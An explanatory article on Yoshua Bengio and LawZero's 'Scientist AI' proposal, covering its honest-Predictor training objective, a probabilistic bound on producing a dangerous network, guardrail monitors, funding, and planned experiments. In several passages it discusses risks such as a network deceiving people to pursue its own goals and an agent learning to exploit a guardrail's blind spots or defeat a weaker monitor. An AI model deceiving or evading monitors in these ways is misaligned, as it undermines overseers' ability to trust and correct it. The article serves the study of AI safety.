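A network might develop goals of its own and give misleading answers to further them. To address this risk, Bengio and colleagues propose training the Predictor to match the probabilities that follow from a fixed set of data and a prior. Under a condition they call consequence invariance, training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. If it skewed its answers to influence people, they would no longer match those probabilities, and the training objective would penalise the error.

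They then set a limit on the chance that training will produce a dangerous Predictor anyway.

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ R × C

The definition of R groups all the networks that could result from random starting weights by how badly they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a billion.

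These numbers are invented, and the strength of the guarantee depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to make coordinated errors, wrongly rating many separate actions as safe. They argue that C is probably small because nothing in training rewards harmful results. LawZero says the case rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

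The claim that accuracy and safety don't conflict means that, in this design, the training that makes the probabilities more accurate also makes coordinated deception less likely. That could be true of a huge Predictor whose network no one can read, and it doesn't imply that short equations predict as well as networks.

An honest system can also be less accurate than a competitor. In the paper, "honest" means that the Predictor's probabilities are calibrated and that it doesn't adjust them to influence anyone. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every day is calibrated, but one who can tell the wet days from the dry ones is far more useful. Bengio and colleagues also aim for the Predictor to use all the information in its data, but they say that competitive accuracy depends on separate premises. One is that facts about the world usually explain what people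 write better than imitation does.

The safety argument also leaves out misuse and honest mistakes. If the data don't reveal a hazard, a Predictor that matches the right probabilities will still miss it. The argument covers a single Predictor and doesn't extend to agents built on top of it, so an opaque tool that the scaffold calls would need its own safety checks.

### Tools, computation and money

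Opaque tools make accurate predictions easier to get, but someone has to find out when each tool is reliable. Chemists can't judge how reliable the toxicity program is for a new chemical family until they have tested enough compounds from that family. Searching for the best candidates makes the problem worse, because the compounds with the highest scores are often ones the program has overrated.

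In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Bengio described a similar problem with guardrails. An AI agent that learns how a guardrail responds could find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. He wants to train the two together as one network so that the agent doesn't learn to exploit questions on which the guardrail is unsure. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are, and the system could refuse requests when that estimate was low. Refusing is safer, but each refusal gives users a reason to switch to a competitor.

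The inference machine also has to be large. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an agent based on the Scientist AI would probably need as much computation and as large a network as the most advanced AI systems. He expects a guardrail to need less because it specialises in predicting harm. But he also said that an agent could defeat a less capable monitor, so it isn't clear how much smaller a guardrail could safely be. A monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the cost of computation. Bengio accepted that estimate but pointed out that companies already bear a similar cost when they use one full-sized language model to monitor another.

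Readable explanations take computation too, because the Predictor has to estimate extra probabilities for every statement it uses to reach an answer.

LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two countries have since committed C$300 million, which LawZero plans to spend partly on researchers and computing infrastructure. That should pay for substantial experiments, but Bengio has said that training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions.

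### Objections about timing and experiments

Critics of the Scientist AI argue that it could arrive too late to matter, because the leading systems are improving quickly and are expensive to match. When Rob Wiblin raised this objection in their podcast interview, Bengio replied that the design can use the same kinds of network and much of the same data as current AI, with a different training objective and a different way of labelling the data. Progress on memory or on learning from new information should therefore carry over. He also plans to build a rough guardrail first, even though it won't meet all the conditions of the proofs, and improve it if there is time.

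This plan makes a useful near-term guardrail more plausible. It does less to show that a full Scientist AI can catch up, because developers would still have to make an unfamiliar training objective work at very large scale. Bengio accepted that success is not guaranteed and argued that the stakes justify trying.

Bengio also expects the Scientist AI to be more capable than current systems, because it would reason in a more structured way and learn causes that stay the same when conditions change. Wiblin doubted this, because if it were true, companies would have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio answered that companies were preoccupied with short-term competition and that he had not yet published the mathematics, which he has since done, in July. His expectation goes further than the evidence. Outside the data they were fitted to, simple theories sometimes do much better than flexible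 models and sometimes no better.

Critics also object that a system that only predicts will learn more slowly than one that acts. Suppose people who take a certain drug die more often than people who don't. The drug may be harmful, or doctors may give it mainly to people who are already very ill. More records of the same kind may not settle the question, but a randomised trial can. They conclude that laboratories that let their AI explore will stay ahead.

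The objection is weaker than it sounds, because a Scientist AI can learn from other people's experiments. Published trials already contain much information about causes. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the system could also learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next.

He suggests using the Predictor to calculate which new experiment would be most informative. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and an experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result under the first and a 10% chance under the second. Whatever the result, one theory will then have a probability of 90%. This reduces the uncertainty by about 0.53 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to settle the question. If a positive result is equally likely under both theories, the experiment reveals nothing about which is right. People could carry out the chosen experiments, but that might be slow. If an AI carried them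 out, it would be an agent, and the July paper doesn't show that such an agent would be safe.

Some critics also doubt that a system without goals stays harmless once people follow its advice. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the best answer might include building a powerful agent to work on the problem. In Bengio's design, the guardrail estimates how much harm an answer could cause and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. This works in the cancer example only if the guardrail can predict what people will do with the answer.

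### Testing a prototype

According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. LawZero's research page lists no benchmark results for a prototype, but the page is incomplete, since it omits the July paper.

Bengio outlined two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train models of fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch, then compare their honesty and capability with those of ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, it would further train a larger existing model with the new objective. This takes much less computation and should give a more capable system, but the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply.

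The second experiment has already run into a difficulty. LawZero found that most of the publicly available models it tried scored lower on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A lower score after LawZero's training therefore wouldn't show that honesty had made the model less capable, because the model might only have lost that artificial advantage.
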